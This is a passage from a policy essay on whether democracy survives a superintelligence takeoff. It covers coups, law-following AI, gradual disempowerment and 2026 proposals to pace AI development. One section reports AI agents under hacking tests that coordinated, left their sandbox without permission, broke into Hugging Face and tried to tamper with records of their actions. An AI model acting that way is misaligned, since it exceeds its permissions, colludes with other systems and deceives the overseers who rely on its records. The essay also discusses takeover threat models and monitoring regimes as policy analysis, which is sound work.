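The premise that the controller can defeat any opposition fails if the opposition also has a superintelligence. One commenter on Dickens's essay doubted that the world was clearly heading for a single dominant AI, and another suggested that several AIs might police one another. The likelihood of such a balance depends on how far ahead the leading AI is, and in a hard takeoff a small lead can quickly become a large one.

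Whether democracy survives also depends on where the rival superintelligences are. If the American and Chinese governments each controlled one, they might restrain each other, but an American who wanted to vote the president out would be no better off. Rival systems can protect democracy only if they are inside the same country and controlled by different institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and competing companies.

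Another reply was that officials would notice DARPA was close to an overwhelming advantage and step in. This is believable if they have years of warning. If they have only months, they would have to learn about an unreleased system, understand it and act before it was strong enough to resist. And if they succeeded, they would have the superintelligence themselves. Early intervention saves democracy only if it leaves control divided among several institutions. If it moves the AI from DARPA to the White House, the same argument applies to the president.

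The same commenter pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not take over the country. But Oppenheimer had no real chance to. The army held the bombs and the aircraft, and anyone who had used a bomb to seize power would still have needed thousands of people to obey orders to collect taxes, patrol streets and run ministries. A superintelligence that could direct robots might do that work itself.

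The example shows that people who build something very powerful often hand it over without a struggle. The commenter also mentioned Anthropic's Glasswing project, in which the company set out to fix security flaws instead of keeping them secret and exploiting them. This is evidence about the motives of the people in charge now, but they made that choice while courts and police could still have punished them for exploiting the flaws.

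Someone outside the United States might find all this irrelevant. As the commenter noted, even if American democracy survived intact, more than 95 percent of the world's population would have no vote in the country that controlled the AI.

### Spreading AI widely

Dickens sees two ways democracy might survive. One is slow progress, with many people controlling AI at every step and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. His follow-up, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), describes a procedure for this. Everyone gets a personal AI that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers improve it slightly, give everyone the improved version, and repeat. A developer who withheld the new version would have to fight everyone else's old versions and would lose.

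Whether one developer could overpower everyone else depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an actor's strength is its number of chips multiplied by the work its software gets out of each one. A developer with a tenth of the world's chips then needs software more than nine times as efficient as everyone else's to outmatch them all. If efficiency doubles every year, the developer would have to withhold its improvements for more than three years, and somebody would probably notice. If it doubles every month, a little over three months is enough. The developer would probably need a smaller lead than this, because the rest of the world would have to agree on what to do, and a much cleverer AI may beat any number of weaker copies.

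Dickens gives the plan to provide everyone with a personal AI perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of working. The best models need supercomputers, and their developers profit from keeping them exclusive. The plan would also give every terrorist an AI, which would be disastrous if attacking turns out to be easier than defending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes liberal democracy as a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy, and this plan avoids despotism by moving closer to anarchy. It also requires someone to keep progress slow. Dickens would prefer a treaty against building such systems at all.

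### An AI that refuses illegal orders

The other way democracy could survive is if a superintelligence protected it and refused any order that would violate people's civil liberties. The people who train it would still be a small group, so Dickens hopes that laws could force them to work in public while they are too weak to resist, but passing those laws in time would be difficult in a hard takeoff.

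If people can correct an AI's commitment to democracy, a dictator can change it too. If developers make the commitment permanent, they can never repair a mistake in how they specified it, and they prevent people from moving to a better system of government if someone discovers one. A commenter suggested using a correctable AI to design the permanent one. Another pointed out that the correctable AI would then have to solve the same problem, and people would have to trust it with the most important design decision they will ever make.

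O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the more modest proposal that AI agents, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and expect them to carry out illegal orders more readily than human officials do. Lawsuits after the fact are a weak safeguard, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state, and a successful coup might leave no independent court to hear the case.

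Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each rule into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

The proposal partly solves the problem of permanence. A legislature can amend the law, so an AI that follows the law leaves people free to change their institutions. For the same reason, the proposal offers little protection against a ruler who controls the legislature. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The act received the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the government had arrested many Communist members. An AI that obeyed any formally valid law would have worked for Hitler from then on. To refuse, it would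 have had to decide that the vote itself was unlawful, and not everyone wants a machine to make such decisions.

Existing law may also fail to cover what AI can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. Writing to a voter is legal, for example, and running ten million AI agents that write to voters around the clock might be legal too. Legislatures could close such gaps if they had time, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

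Copies of one model behave alike, which could help or hurt democracy. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and there is a 10 percent chance that its training made it refuse, there is a 90 percent chance that no robot will refuse. But if careful training raises the chance of refusal to 99 percent, the robots are a better safeguard than the soldiers, because all of them will almost certainly refuse. Anyone who can retrain the model could remove that safeguard. In a hard takeoff, a new version might replace the model within weeks, so inspectors would have to test every version, including those that a company uses only internally.

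### Goldstein and Salib's defence of liberal institutions

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are much more hopeful. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions even for a far future of transformative AI and settlements in space. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating capital, but wrongly concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis that only a new system could end. Property rights and free contracts kept the economy growing, and voters created the welfare state. Nobody could have predicted the details, and the idea that a coal miner's successor might be an ultrasound technician would have made no sense in Marx's time.

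Their case for markets has three parts. First, prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. An AI planner could process such knowledge far better than Soviet officials did, but much of it exists only because people choose between real goods at real prices. Second, markets tend to move resources to whoever values them most, and AI should help by making it easier to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. Third, competition rewards invention. They are not very worried about monopoly, because rivals invent substitutes and democracies can break up companies that grow too large. Neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

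They test democracy in the same way, by asking whether the usual arguments for it would still hold. The last column of the table below adds how a hard takeoff with one clear leader could affect each argument.

| Argument for democracy | Goldstein and Salib's verdict for the far future | In a hard takeoff with one leader |
|---|---|---|
| Many voters together know more than a few rulers | Weaker, because technology makes individual predictions more accurate | Voters have little time to learn what is happening |
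| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | About as strong as now | A leader with obedient machines needs few supporters |
| Voting rights make promises to the poor believable | Unclear, possibly stronger | The poor cannot revolt, so nobody needs to promise them anything |
| Voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies | Stronger, because there is more uncertainty and dictators may live longer | The next election may come too late |
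| People with different values can compromise | Stronger, because there will be more kinds of minds to disagree | The strongest side has no need to compromise |

The argument about public goods comes from a theory of how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader of 1,000 people has $100,000 to spend. If the leader needs only ten supporters to stay in office, each can be bribed with $10,000. If the leader needs 501, each bribe is only about $200, and spending the money on a clinic worth $500 to each person is a better way to win their support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change. But the theory depends on how many people a leader actually needs, and in most countries they include soldiers, police and tax collectors as well as voters. If AI can do their jobs, the number could fall back towards ten even if the constitution still requires the support of 501.

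The argument about promises has a similar weakness. When the poor threaten revolution, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the offer believable. If a revolution could never succeed, the rich would have no reason to make the offer. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might also strengthen ordinary citizens, and that AI agents with goals of their own might make demands on their rulers. Neither possibility is reassuring, since the first might let any citizen cause a catastrophe and the second makes democracy depend on AI that people have failed to control.

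They accept that some rules would have to change. Like Bostrom and his colleagues, they worry that the rich could buy elections by copying AI voters. They suggest denying the vote to any AI that merely does what a person wants, since it would duplicate that person's vote, and capping the combined vote of all other AIs.

### How much time the defence needs

*Liberalism Forever* draws on history that took place over decades. Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, and Britain did not pay its first state pensions until 1909. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. The federal lawsuit alone took about four and a half years. If technology had advanced at ten times its normal pace, the lawsuit would have spanned about 45 years of normal progress.

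Rose Hadshar, who has studied AI-enabled coups, doubts that existing checks on power would still work in a hard takeoff. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says these checks evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that people with vast AI workforces might bypass them. According to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, her co-author Davidson thinks there may be a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years and says political institutions have no serious strategy for it.

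Goldstein and Salib respond to the fear that one actor will win everything by pointing out that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world. They see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, divided government and individual rights all work against it. This is a good reason to doubt that countries would voluntarily set up a dominant institution. The argument is weaker for a hard takeoff, because no earlier institution had a technology that could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

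Goldstein and Salib also write that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily decide to seize the company or regulate it heavily. Dickens would ask who would enforce that decision. Goldstein and Salib are right if the state is stronger than the company, but a stronger company could ignore the vote. They acknowledge that politics might be extremely different if the government owned one dominant AGI.

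The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. *Liberalism Forever* makes a strong case for keeping markets and elections as long as several powers can still check one another. It offers little guidance for a period of months in which one of them might escape those checks. Institutions that people could have adapted over 40 years may not survive those months.

### Losing influence without a takeoff

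A slow transition would not necessarily be safe for democracy either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI ability or any attempt by an AI to seize power. Institutions now serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed that work.

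About 60 percent of American output goes to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If machines do the work, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments also depend on workers. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment raised about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. A state that relies on these taxes needs healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

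The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws protecting workers. A company or country that kept people in charge out of principle might fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI obedient would not be enough.

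In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) extends the argument to armies. Once a country's military strength no longer depends on its population, its elites could undo public education and refuse to pay for a basic income. Carvalho compares ordinary people to the samurai, whose skill with the sword lost its value when peasant conscripts had modern rifles. Some historical evidence supports the link between usefulness and rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. Carvalho presents the collapse of democracy as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

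Goldstein and Salib think this underestimates voters. People who cannot find work will vote for redistribution, and enough of it would keep them the economy's main customers. They also argue that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. Oil states can ignore their citizens because the government owns the oil and needs few people to sell it. If citizens own the AI, the government needs their taxes, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers strike. Norway has enormous oil wealth and remains a responsive democracy.

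The comparison with a strike is the weakest part of this reply. A government cannot confiscate a striking miner's skill, but it can confiscate a data centre and keep it running. Norway was also a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff the police, the army and the ministries. But Norway does show that a country with strong institutions can keep them after its sources of income change greatly.

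*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People may well interrupt it. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment and Hollywood writers won limits on AI after nearly five months on strike. But a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance has to come early.

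A slow loss of influence would give citizens several elections in which to object, though the danger might never become obvious. A hard takeoff would alarm them much more but leave much less time to respond. Avoiding a coup during a hard takeoff would not be enough to preserve liberal democracy, because the surviving elected government would still have little need for its citizens' work.

### Whether democracy would still be justified

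Some philosophers question whether democracy deserves to survive if it handles great dangers badly. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, starts from the work of the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, or even which generation they belonged to. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office.

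Porter and Gibbons reply that people choosing behind Rawls's veil would care a great deal about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. No generation would want earlier generations to have followed principles that got everybody killed. They cite Ord's estimate that the risk over the next century is about one in six. Yet most voters know little about politics, have little reason to correct their own biases, and reward politicians for quick results. Nobody knows whether democracy reduces existential risk better than every alternative, so people behind the veil have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

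Porter and Gibbons would allow experiments with liberal systems that are not democratic, such as giving better-informed citizens more influence or choosing lawmakers from the citizenry by lot. Freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the other liberties would stay, which rules out ordinary dictatorship. They do not claim that any of these systems would work better, and they say that other considerations could outweigh theirs, especially Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports people's self-respect.

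Their argument is strongest against Popper's view that democracy is valuable because it lets people remove bad rulers and so correct mistakes. If a hard takeoff caused human extinction within months, no one would be left to remove the rulers or correct the mistake.

But tyranny could also become permanent, which Porter and Gibbons count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose democracy leaves a 10 percent risk of extinction, while rule by experts cuts this to 8 percent but adds a 5 percent risk of permanent tyranny. The total risk of existential catastrophe then rises to about 12.6 percent. An experiment with unequal votes is reasonable if people can end it when it fails. A hard takeoff is the worst time to try one, because the people with extra power might gain the means to keep it forever. AI might also weaken the argument that voters are too ignorant, because a reliable AI adviser could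 inform them.

A harder question is whether democracy would be justified if a superintelligence really were wise and kind. One commenter on Dickens's essay called fixed rules a second-best solution that people need because they cannot fully trust a government. A perfectly trustworthy ruler could make an exception whenever a rule gave a bad result, but citizens would have no safe way to find out whether they had such a ruler, and a clever tyrant would make the same promises. Goldstein and Salib offer a more cautious arrangement, in which an AI can propose policies and defend them in public but has no special power to impose them. People would keep most of the benefit of good advice and could still reject bad advice.

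### Voting, rights and the rule of law

Dickens cares less about voting than about property rights and individual liberties. He wrote "liberalism" in his first draft, but changed it to "liberal democracy" because people take "liberalism" to mean the opposite of conservatism. His follow-up adds that one superintelligence under majority control could force everyone to live as the majority wished. One commenter thought liberal democracy would hardly matter, because a superintelligence could manipulate public opinion, and even talk people out of their property, without breaking any law. Another partly disagreed, and thought rights and the rule of law would probably still make sense even if democracy did not.

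Ranking rights above voting is reasonable as a judgment about what makes people's lives go well. Most people would rather keep their home, their religion and their freedom to speak than their one vote among millions. The ranking is less convincing as a guide to what to protect first, because rights need somebody to enforce them. The blog No Set Gauge notes that protecting everyone's freedom takes a central authority, which attracts people who want power. Democracy lets people create a strong government and still remove it at elections. Without the vote, they would have to hope that the government kept respecting their rights.

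Dickens notes that liberal societies have done little for animals, which cannot assert any rights, and that almost all animals live much worse lives than people do. Citizens with no vote, no useful work and no means of resistance would be in a similar position and might be treated similarly.

Voting can continue without giving anyone power, as it does in the happier ending of "AI 2027", where a small committee chooses to allow elections. Votes and rights are effective because the people in charge obey courts that rule against them. Before a takeoff, legislators could therefore test any plan for controlling advanced AI by asking what would happen if the AI's operators lost a lawsuit or an election and refused to accept the result. If the AI would keep working for them and nobody else could stop it, the plan would leave democracy in the position that Dickens describes.

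## Slowing AI down without giving anyone too much power

A government could avoid a confrontation with the operators of a superintelligence by stopping them from building it until courts and legislatures were ready, but someone would need the power to order this. An agency that could inspect every large data centre, halt one company's research and let another's continue would in effect choose who got superintelligence. To protect its citizens from an intelligence explosion, a government would need enough power to stop one, and it might use that same power to escape its own courts and voters.

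This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI was speeding up research inside the companies and they lost control of some of their systems. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate tests of their hacking skills. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

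### A programme for governments

That September, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow it, and prepare for the effects. Governments would design the measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking.

Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and existing reporting laws mostly don't cover this. Under the programme, a leading company might have to report how much of its research AI does, how fast its algorithms are improving, and how it divides spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Those spending figures would also improve the estimates of $r$. Independent evaluators could test a system before the company used it internally, or work inside the company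 permanently, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

A government could slow research by requiring good monitoring before a company continues, or by limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Regulators and data centre operators could prepare to pause a particular research job without shutting down the whole building. Companies might have to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and say whether they would try to deter another country's automated research.

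Preparation includes emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. Chan and colleagues also suggest buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, publishing the rules that government AI systems follow, and giving citizens' groups AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses.

They warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Suppose, for example, that a law forbids progress at more than double the earlier pace. METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so an official could use the same evidence to clear the company or to shut down its research.

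### Calls for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. An agreement to pause would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic could stop alone at any time, but it thought this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

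The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a petition in July asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

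Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take long enough to make each one safe, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, he wrote, a pause would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
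2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally awkward, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Governments could grant an exemption, but antitrust law is also one of the checks on companies that become too powerful.

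According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. For anyone worried about coups, holding them back would be worse than no slowdown, because it would widen the gap between the companies' private systems and everyone else's.

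President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to keep China down and exclude it from governing AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had recently accused AI companies of stoking fears about hacking to create demand for their own security products (Entrepreneur, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could 'Outrun Our Ability to Understand and Control'*).

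In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace, though not an argument against slowing down.

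### Harder to inspect than missiles

A pause in AI development would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but a missile has one use, while the same chips can run existing models for customers or train a new one, and the data centre looks the same from above either way. Anthropic adds that a developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. It cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that countries can verify difficult agreements, but says such verification systems took decades to build.

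Inspectors under that treaty could watch the missiles being destroyed, but a model is a file, so a company can keep a copy of one it claims to have deleted. In a software intelligence explosion, every gain in efficiency also lets a hidden project do more with the same chips, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

The most detailed attempt to solve this is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the plan is meant to prevent both a loss of control and a monopoly held by a few executives, officials or states. Under the plan, AI research becomes transparent, and many companies and countries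 catch up with the leaders.

As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, so there would be no world regulator. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. This would be far less intrusive than the worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes, because inspectors would watch data centres instead of people.

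The other 1 percent of computing power is a smaller problem at an ordinary pace than in a hard takeoff. If one secret project had all of it, its software would need to be 99 times as efficient as everyone else's to do the same amount of AI work. Gaining that much efficiency would take about four years if efficiency triples annually, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. According to the plan, a secret project could not keep up, since the open projects would also be improving. If the open projects paused completely, inspectors would have to find the secret one before it caught up.

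Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens. A METR employee argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing how companies train their models would make it much harder to hide secret loyalties in them. But governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead. The employee expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

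Another objection is that powerful countries would have the most say over the rules. In the scenario, countries ban a training method when most of them consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises this as a way for powerful countries to force decisions on others, albeit well-informed ones. Smaller countries would gain the right to see what was happening but very little power to stop it, though this is still better than learning about a takeoff after it is over.

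### Outside evaluators and voluntary promises

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

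Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Narrow categories of redaction can also cover a lot of material, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed.

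OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A five-week delay would matter little at the old pace of AI progress, but at ten times that pace, about a year's worth of progress by the old standard would happen before the findings came out.

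Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

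The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could still be useful, because a country without advanced AI would otherwise hear about an incident only if the company or its government chose to disclose it.

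### A ban, or a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would then need licences. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports, and some offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

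The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress, and both versions remained in committee. The day after the Democrats won both houses in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded that the party make a pause and a ban its first priority. In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could still veto the bill if it passed.

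The threshold for the pause would be hard to keep up to date because the head of the department would adjust it only once a year. If software efficiency triples annually, a model that needs $10^{25}$ operations now will need a third as many in a year. At ten times that pace, it would need about 1/59,000 as many, and companies could build very capable systems far below the limit. The permanent ban avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do, but it requires somebody to judge whether a machine would be superintelligent before it is built.

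On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would limit the speed of AI development instead of banning it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

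In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time. If each round takes three months and makes AI ten times better, adding a 90-day wait would cut the number of rounds a year from four to two, and the yearly gain from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. That still allows a hard takeoff if two rounds are enough to reach superintelligence. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

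Two AI Futures Project researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, doubted that regulators could judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They feared that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic could answer Bullock by supporting a bill that contains Amodei's proposals.

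### The cost of waiting

A man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Amodei also takes seriously the risk that slowing AI could delay cures. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

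About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause ten million extra deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it took, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. This holds only if people use the year to make AI safer, and the delay still wouldn't help the man with cancer. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the partial answer that even AI frozen at today's level would, over the next 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. The Sanders bill is harsher here than it needs to be, because during the pause nobody could fine-tune a model above the threshold, even for cancer research.

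The worry about rivals is strongest when only one side slows down. If American companies were six months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at full speed, the lead would disappear in a year. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, and wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China. The controls protect the lead but give China less reason to agree. Plan A offers China a real share of the technology, which makes a deal more attractive to China but much harder to win support for in Washington. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

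People who fear government power worry that temporary controls will become permanent. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because his successors kept renewing it. Congress can pass a resolution to end such an emergency, but the president can veto it.

### Legal basis, time limits, appeals and divided control

Liberal governments already have ways to make strong powers safer. The main measures of 2026 do badly on at least one of them:

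| Measure | Legal force | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | As long as companies comply | Each company, with an outside auditor |
| Paris Call | None | No deadlines | Each country or company that signed |
| Amodei's waiting period | Needs a new law | 60 to 90 days for each model | Not settled |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Would be federal law | Pause until the department is ready; permanent ban | A cabinet department |
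| Plan A | Needs an international agreement and national laws | Delays superintelligence until 2040 | National regulators, who check one another |

A statute that says when the government may halt research, and on what evidence, could limit the president as well as the companies. A voluntary promise may look more liberal because it gives the government no new power, but a company can break it just when keeping it becomes expensive, and a president can reward friendly companies informally, with nothing for a court to review. The president can also already redirect computing power under the Defense Production Act.

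The bill's pause has no fixed end. A president who wanted to prolong it could leave posts in the new department empty. Congress could instead let a pause expire after six months unless both houses voted to renew it. Legislatures are too slow to keep up with a hard takeoff, but they would have far fewer developments to follow while research was paused.

Appeals need a similar adjustment, because a ruling might come too late to matter if a company could continue its research during the lawsuit. The order to pause should therefore stay in force while judges hear the case. A mistaken pause would delay the company's work by some months, but that is better than a mistaken permission that might be impossible to reverse. The judges should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days and help from independent experts who can see the secret evidence. Competitors should also be able to challenge a permission,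 so that they have a remedy if the government favours one company.

Control is easier to divide if one group measures AI progress and another has the power to order a pause. Evaluators could report to Congress and the courts as well as to the president, so that no single office could hide a warning or invent one. Any pause would also have to cover the government's own laboratories and military contractors. If it exempted them, the government would have the only AI still improving, while the companies, legislators and judges meant to restrain the government would have only older models.
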